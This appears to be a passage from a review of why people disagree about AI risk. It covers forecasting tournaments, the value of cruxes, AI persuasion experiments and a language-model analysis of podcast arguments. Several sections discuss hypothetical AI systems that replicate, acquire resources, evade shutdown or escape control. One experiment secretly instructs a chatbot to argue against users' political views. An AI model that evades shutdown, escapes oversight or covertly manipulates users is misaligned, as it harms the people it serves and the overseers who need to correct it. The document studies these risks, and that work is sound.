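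Thresholds also have drawbacks. Researchers who treat a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally severe make a value judgement for their respondents, and any scale of deaths and dollars omits some of what Slovic thought people care about. Likelihood scales also need finer steps. The lowest option in the 2018 survey was "less than 5%", which covers both one in 25 and one in a million.

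People need help to use such small numbers, for example a ladder that compares them with familiar risks. Such help makes a questionnaire longer and only partly solves the problem. Sunstein cites experiments on nuclear waste and radon in which outrage about nuclear waste affected people's perception of the threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After people saw comparisons with normal risk levels, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

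Researchers can also ask for written reasons, as the Delphi study did. If an expert rates the impact of extinction as low and writes "this will never happen", the researchers know that she has misunderstood the question and can ask her again. But if each reason took two minutes to write, explaining 36 ratings (the likelihood and impact of 18 risks) would add 72 minutes to a survey that few experts were willing to complete anyway. Researchers would also have to read and classify the answers, and some of the reasons may be justifications that people thought of after rating a risk based on their feelings. Asking for reasons on two or three randomly chosen risks would take much less time.

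A survey about AI could also test for these effects directly by adapting the experiment on nuclear power. Half of the respondents would read that fewer groups are trying to attack power grids with AI than they might think. Everyone would then estimate how many people would die if an attack succeeded. The text would give no information about the damage, so if those who read it gave lower estimates, their beliefs about likelihood would probably be affecting their answers about impact. The researchers would have to avoid saying that attacks are unlikely because grids have become more robust, since respondents could then reasonably conclude that a successful attack would also do less damage.

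## Disagreements about causes and likelihood

Human extinction is a good case for studying disagreements about likelihood, because nearly everyone who argues about whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 agrees that this would be terrible. They mostly disagree about how likely it is, and their estimates can differ more than a hundredfold.

From June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances of several threats to humanity. They had incentives to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear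 and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute set up a second project to test both suspicions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The second project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and researchers with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give a chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between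 the two groups is weak evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Participants read background material, debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

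The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, so may have been just as worried as before.

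Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the other group's case largely matched that group's own. However, a few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument well without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026), about 34% of the 29 scholars, all of whom had completed one, said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. The figures therefore leave out collaborations that broke down.

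### How to score a crux

The organisers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about the years to 2030. Participants estimated how likely the answer to each question was to be "yes", and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

The organisers then scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance, and she gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her 20% will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to what she believes now:

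0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If p is her current probability and q is her new one, the value of an answer is

q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Averaging over "yes" and "no" answers, she expects the new estimate to improve her forecasting score by 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by an expected 0.217, so the question provides about 2.1% of the maximum improvement.

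That sounds tiny, partly because the formula gives little weight to small changes of mind. Alice expects the answer to move her estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average, whereas the crystal ball would move it by 32. The question therefore moves her estimate about a sixth as far but has only about a fiftieth of the value.

Alice's question would still have been among the best for the concerned group. The table shows the value of five real questions to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum.

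| By 2030 … | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| the median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 0.43% | 1.15% |
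| top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects evidence more than deference, because if people who reason well have changed their minds, something surprising has probably happened. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes, since the median member of both groups would learn nothing from whether US economic growth averages 4% or more, or from whether the government requires companies to test AI systems before release.

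These scores assume that people can predict how they would react, which is doubtful. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. After thinking about the question for about ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected such disasters to raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%, but after about an hour the estimate was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would barely affect their estimates, but shortly afterwards some of them lowered those estimates because of political attention to AI.

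Another approach is to wait until a question is answered and see how people react. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes CruxBench, a benchmark in which language models name cruxes and each crux is scored by how far a prediction market moves when the answer arrives. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the time of the answer at random. This method needs questions that resolve soon, so it can't directly test what would change people's minds about 2100.

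### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement, so the organisers also calculated how far apart each sceptic and each concerned participant would expect to be once it was answered.

The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate by themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the most helpful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The table shows the pair with the median result, under the report's aliases.

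| Chance of existential catastrophe | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The organisers combined the two into 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%.

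A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because she would react much more strongly than he would. The expected gap shrinks only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure her.

It shrinks so little because Yael's current estimate already allows for both answers. With her own 31.5% probability of a "yes", her future estimate averages exactly 22.9%, the same as her estimate now. That average should fall only if a "yes" is less likely than she thinks. With the combined probability of 22.2%, it falls to 21.9%, which accounts for practically all of the one-point reduction. Even if Blake's 15% is right, it falls only to 21.1%.

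A question can close a large gap between two people's forecasts only if they expect different answers and both forecasts depend heavily on the answer. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will almost completely agree. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, since otherwise they would already disagree less. The example shows that such a question can exist, but the project didn't find one.

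The sceptics' low initial estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to rise. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The questions also cover only the first seven years of a period that runs to 2100.

Participants may also have imagined different events when answering the same question. A concerned participant asked about an AI that resists shutdown might picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that only technically meets the definition. Yet both might react the same way to the same real event. The organisers also never asked how people would react if several cruxes came true together, though the combination could matter more than any single crux.

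### What early answers can show

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, and an early answer may do little to settle the disagreement. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem.

The sceptics gave this a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% for the concerned group. But neither group expected the answer to affect their disagreement much. The median concerned participant would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 20% if the answer were yes and about 24% if it were no. The median sceptic would put it at 0.12% if yes and 0.10% if no.

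In the earlier tournament, experts predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is some evidence that they underestimate the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence that they underestimate the chance of extinction, because the sceptics in the 2023 project already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100.

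Early answers can also be misleading, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can get a "yes" at any time but usually can't get a "no" until the deadline. The METR question was expected to narrow the gap mainly if the answer was "no", which can't be known for another four years.

### How the gap changes with the definition

The two groups' estimates were closer for less extreme outcomes, and closer still over a longer period. The table shows their median probabilities for outcomes caused by AI. The wider set of bad outcomes consists of extinction, a halving of the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

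| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The first two rows can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement is about what happens after a disaster starts. The concerned group's probability is about 167 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe, but 32 times for the death of most of humanity. If every existential catastrophe begins with deaths on that scale, the medians imply that such a disaster would have about a 63% chance of becoming existential according to the concerned group, and about 12% according to the sceptics. On the logarithmic method, roughly two thirds of the gap then comes from disagreement about whether the mass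 deaths would happen, and one third from disagreement about whether humanity would recover. This split is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the dispute is mainly about whether the mass deaths would happen.

The two groups' median forecasts over 1,000 years are close because the sceptics expect bad outcomes later. The sceptics' median forecasts for the wider set of outcomes were 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% between 2200 and 3023, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group. (The medians for separate periods don't add up to the median for the whole.) The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

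The near-agreement shouldn't be taken too literally. The median sceptic was still more optimistic about the full 1,000 years than at least three quarters of the concerned group, and there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology even several decades ahead. But the sceptics didn't regard AI as harmless, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement

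The sceptics in the 2023 project had studied the case for AI risk, but many AI experts haven't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate-level training in machine learning. Field asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it.

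People who knew more about such ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

The evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Roughly 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people. Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety or work on it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme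 in Cambridge, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three of them about the dangers of advanced technology. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the texts had an effect.

A live event produced a clearer change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard University discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside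 interference.

Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven bands, and 61% chose the same band both times. The average change was largest among people who knew little about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
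|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from just two people. Before the event, estimates didn't differ significantly by familiarity, whereas one would expect them to rise with familiarity if knowing the arguments usually makes people more worried. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates.

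The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so its estimates are weak evidence about the public's views. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the second survey immediately followed the event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. The event's speaker and moderator also wrote the study. At most, the results suggest that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates. This fits with the 2023 project, in which sceptics who already had settled views changed theirs little over eight weeks.

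### Causes, speed and starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement about existential catastrophe:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

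Only the question about goals is purely about causes, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term. How hard it would be to kill everyone is a question about downstream effects, because it concerns what happens after an AI turns against people, even though it affects probability estimates. Society's response involves both causes and effects, since governments might prevent a disaster or limit the damage.

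If AI develops more slowly, a catastrophe could come later, which makes it less likely to happen before a given date. The sceptics argued that even after AI can do most mental work, robots will take longer to develop and companies will take time to adopt the technology. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through people or computer systems instead of robots. The speed of progress may also affect whether a catastrophe ever happens. Experts in the institute's 2026 panel gave a higher probability of catastrophe for rapid progress than for slow progress.

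Participants didn't always agree on what fast progress would mean, though. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median estimate was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Many participants would therefore still disagree about the danger even if they agreed about the speed of progress.

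Starting assumptions can matter even more. The sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group tended to list the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic thinks that five things must go wrong and gives each a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If a concerned person thinks that five things must go right and gives each a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. (These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the groups' initial medians.)

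Evidence about one cause would do little to reconcile these two people. Doubling one of the sceptic's five probabilities to 50% would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction only to 0.2%, and raising one of the concerned person's to 99% would lower theirs only to 19%. To agree, they would have to settle whether survival or extinction is the normal outcome when something more intelligent than humans arrives.

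The sceptics and the concerned group look to different precedents. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that they generally see the world as more resilient than the concerned group does. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both precedents are real, and no experiment can show which one applies to AI.

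The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments. Both gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI that most people who had thought carefully about the problem would accept. If this happened, the median concerned participant would lower the probability of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic would leave it at 0.1%. The sceptics would respond more to a demonstration. If evaluators found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would raise the probability to 1%.

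## Disagreements about downstream effects

AI is already being used for political persuasion, and people disagree about the consequences, whereas disagreements about human extinction are mostly about whether it will happen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The experts in the Delphi study put false information among the five most severe AI risks, but some researchers who study political communication doubt that AI will have much effect on elections.

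An AI-made message can harm a democracy only if somebody produces it, voters see it, and some of them believe it. Enough of those voters must then act differently, or lose trust in institutions, to matter. Researchers know a fair amount about the first three steps but much less about what happens after that.

### Production and exposure

Hardly anyone disputes that AI can produce political falsehoods. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, accepts that AI can make convincing false text, audio and video at low cost. But its review of the elections of 2023 and 2024 found that little of this material spread widely. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British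 general election.

These counts have weaknesses. They include only the AI content that researchers recognised, and well-written text is harder to spot than a clumsy fake video. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, also found less deception than researchers had expected, but describes a wider range of political uses than journalists and fact-checkers were looking for.

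Simon and Altay think exposure is the main bottleneck. Voters have limited attention, and campaigns already send them more than they can read. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out, and they could find plenty before AI. More supply therefore doesn't necessarily lead people to consume more.

Most experiments can't test this, because they pay people to read or discuss the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes "under enforced exposure". *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, and concludes that campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion.

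### Two experiments on belief

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In the first, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. The AI moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000, but moved people by only 8.3 points. Many returned for coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but it didn't improve their results significantly. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human writing speed. Those limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation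 from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

In the second study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

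The covert campaign changed support for a UBI of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation changed it by 21. These figures are shares of people who changed sides, whereas the 13 points in the British study are an average movement along a scale. Velez and colleagues also report average movements on a five-point scale, of 0.49 points for the open conversation and 0.05 for the covert campaign. The distance from 1 to 5 is four points, so all three averages can be converted into shares of the scale's length.

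| | Did people meet the argument? | Average shift, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Yes, for a median of 14 minutes | 13% |
| Open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Yes | 12% |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 60% did at least once | 1% |

The two studies therefore agree closely on what happens when a person discusses politics with a persuasive AI. They differ because the covert campaign rarely led to such a discussion.

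The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times the covert campaign's 0.034. Exposure explains part of the difference, since 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers had already added an economics story and suggested topics to the platform because exposure was far lower than they expected. When they corrected for exposure, the covert effect doubled to 0.068.

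Timing may explain another part of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation within a day of the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14, again about double. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal. The remaining difference, a factor of about 2.6, could be due to the covert chatbot's weaker message. Its sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

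Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI fades as much, it will shrink from 12% to about 2%. So comparing 21 points with 1 probably exaggerates the long-term difference between the two methods, unless the covert effect fades just as fast.

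The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero. A company might shift opinion more by training a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even with this restrained campaign, the covert group found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

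### From beliefs to votes and institutions

There is some evidence that AI can change what people do. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3%. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

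Evidence about votes is weaker. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a six-minute conversation moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100, but people may not vote for the candidate they say they prefer. Simon and Altay cite 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

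Those experiments, however, tested older methods. Simon and Altay also relied on research in which language models were no better than the most effective existing messages. More recently, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that new models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. This weakens the essay's argument about belief but not its argument about exposure. According to figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of US conversations with the chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

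A small effect could still decide a close vote. If 30% of voters (an invented figure) used chatbots that all pushed them toward the same side, and the chatbots won over a net 1% of these users, that side's vote share would rise by 0.3 points, enough to turn 49.8% into 50.1%. But Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election than on UBI.

The best reply to Simon and Altay is that AI could damage a democracy without changing anyone's vote. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses democracy in Africa, describes how automated systems could discredit an election before it takes place, or flood public debate with distracting claims until people stop trying to work out what to trust. The paper warns that once trust erodes, "even accurate information may fail to restore legitimacy". If this is right, experiments that measure opinions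 about a policy miss most of the harm.

Simon and Altay find the flooding argument unconvincing because most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and mainstream outlets in Western democracies have so far used AI with restraint. But they accept that flooding is a concern where people are very unsure whom to trust, and they limit their essay to broadly democratic systems. The paper on Africa also covers authoritarian governments, such as Uganda's, which blocked social media around the 2021 election in response to the removal of government-linked accounts. Both could be right about different countries. The effect of flooding in a particular country probably depends on whether enough voters still share a source they believe.

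Experiments on individuals cannot show whether AI content would make a whole country stop accepting its election results. A flood of such content would reach almost everyone at once, so researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison. Simon and Altay mention a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made people find all kinds of media less credible, even after they learned that the videos were fake. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages shifted attitudes and support for candidates, but had weaker and less consistent effects on people's willingness to treat political opponents fairly. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence so far rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

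### What podcast guests disagree about

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it will be even harder for persuasive AI to reach people in future. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he said he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks such messages, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse this argument and nearly 2,000 other conclusions about AI from the podcast's interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others between 2018 and 2026.

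Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version. A premise could be a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition, or a value judgement. The models also added unstated premises that an argument seemed to need.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about a topic with every pessimistic one, even when the guests had never met. For each pair, they used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they used the models to look for conflicting premises and identify the root conflicts, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

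The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about extinction, but in only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about AI's effect on human relationships. People who seem to disagree about AI companions are therefore often making claims that could both be true. The table shows which kinds of premises led to the disagreements.

| Type of conflict | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
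|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4%* |

*This figure covers all conflicts about relationships, not only root ones. The rest of each column consists mostly of conflicts over definitions.

Guests disagreed about facts much less than expected given how often they mentioned them. In the pairs about extinction, facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root conflicts. Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration also suggested that disagreements about extinction have little to do with values. Values seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, but this part of the analysis rests on only 65 conclusions, and the excess of conflicts about values was not statistically significant.

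To check the method, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 summaries of what guests had said, then compared their work with the models' version. They fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, at least one of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. Both rounds used the same 30 summaries, and the researchers had revised their prompts in response to such checks, so new material might give slightly worse results. The students didn't check how the models sorted conflicts into types, and the percentages depend on that sorting.

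### Jobs that disappear, and what happens next

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, agree that automation will take away jobs. Altman told Fridman that every technological revolution eliminates some jobs, improves others and creates new ones. He expects AI to do the same and to make society much richer. Dalio also thinks automation is good on average, but believes it widens gaps in wealth, opportunity and education, and wants governments to treat it as an emergency.

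Koçak and colleagues find four root conflicts. Two are causal, about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without new policies. The other two are evaluative, about whether the transition is desirable overall and whether a change that helps people on average but hurts many of them calls for urgent action.

In a made-up example, an optimist and a pessimist of this kind both expect AI to eliminate ten million jobs. The optimist thinks 10% of those workers, or one million, will still be worse off five years later, while the pessimist thinks 50%, or five million, will be. Studies of earlier layoffs could narrow this gap. But even if the pessimist accepted the lower figure, she might still call the situation an emergency because other people's gains do nothing for the million who lose out, and better data on layoffs wouldn't change her mind about that.

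Altman and Dalio may disagree less about values than the analysis suggests. Altman approves of people moving from worse jobs to better ones, and in his argument Dalio treats inequality and disenfranchisement as serious harms. Most people would accept both judgements. They may judge the transition differently mainly because they picture different outcomes. Three of the four root conflicts also depend on premises that Dalio never stated, which the models inferred from the rest of his argument.

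### Whether a failure can be undone

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control permanently. He and LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether humanity would get a second chance after a serious failure.

LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, so developers can add safeguards along the way, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. He also argues that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. He adds that extinction, unlike most cybersecurity failures, would leave no chance to recover.

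The models found seven conflicts between the two, of which three are root conflicts. The first is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two are about recovery. One is whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and the other is whether the history of countermeasures against new technologies is evidence about failures that nobody survives.

Recoverability makes a large difference to the overall risk. Suppose two people both expect 20 serious losses of control over the next century. One thinks each has a 0.1% chance of being irreversible, and the other thinks 5%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is

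1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% for the first person

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% for the second

The two people agree on how often AI will escape control, but one thinks an irreversible failure is more than thirty times as likely as the other does. A good safety record would take a long time to settle the question, because even if the more pessimistic person is right, there is a 36% chance that humanity recovers from all 20 failures. If AI systems keep improving, as Yampolskiy expects, the early failures may also be the easiest to survive.

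### Causal disagreements on both sides of the event

Koçak and colleagues count as causal any claim that one thing causes, influences or prevents another, whether it concerns what leads to an event or what follows from it. The causal conflicts in this analysis are therefore not necessarily disagreements about likelihood. When people disagree about how likely an event is, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend studying causes, by which they mean the causes of the event.

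The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to find security flaws could reach the internet by itself, a causal premise about how people might lose control. LeCun's claim that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones is a causal premise about what would happen afterwards. Forecasts can also combine different effects. Altman predicted that jobs would disappear and that society would become richer as a result.

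Causal conflicts make up 40.1% of the root conflicts about extinction, but this figure therefore doesn't show how much of that debate is about likelihood. To find out, researchers would have to choose an event and check whether each disputed premise concerns something before or after it. If the event is "AI eliminates many jobs", both causal conflicts between Altman and Dalio are about impact. If it is "an AI escapes human control", LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement over the pace of progress is about likelihood, and their disagreement over recovery is about impact. If the event is human extinction, all three root conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy are about likelihood.

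### What counts as harm

People can also disagree about impact because they disagree about what is harmful. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better immediately and that users began to feel less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms and said he preferred real human interaction.

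The models classified every conflict between Kuyda and Huberman as evaluative. Koçak and colleagues interpret Huberman as not contesting Kuyda's measurements but doubting that comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as human connection. This may read too much into his silence. He was talking about dating, not replying to Kuyda, and might well dispute her figures if he saw them.

An imaginary study follows 1,000 people who use an AI companion for a year. At the end, 100 of them feel lonelier, and another 300 feel no lonelier but see their friends less. Someone who judges harm only by how people feel would count 100 cases, while someone who also thinks seeing friends less is bad in itself would count 400. Their estimates of impact differ fourfold even though both accept all the study's results, and a larger study wouldn't bring them closer.

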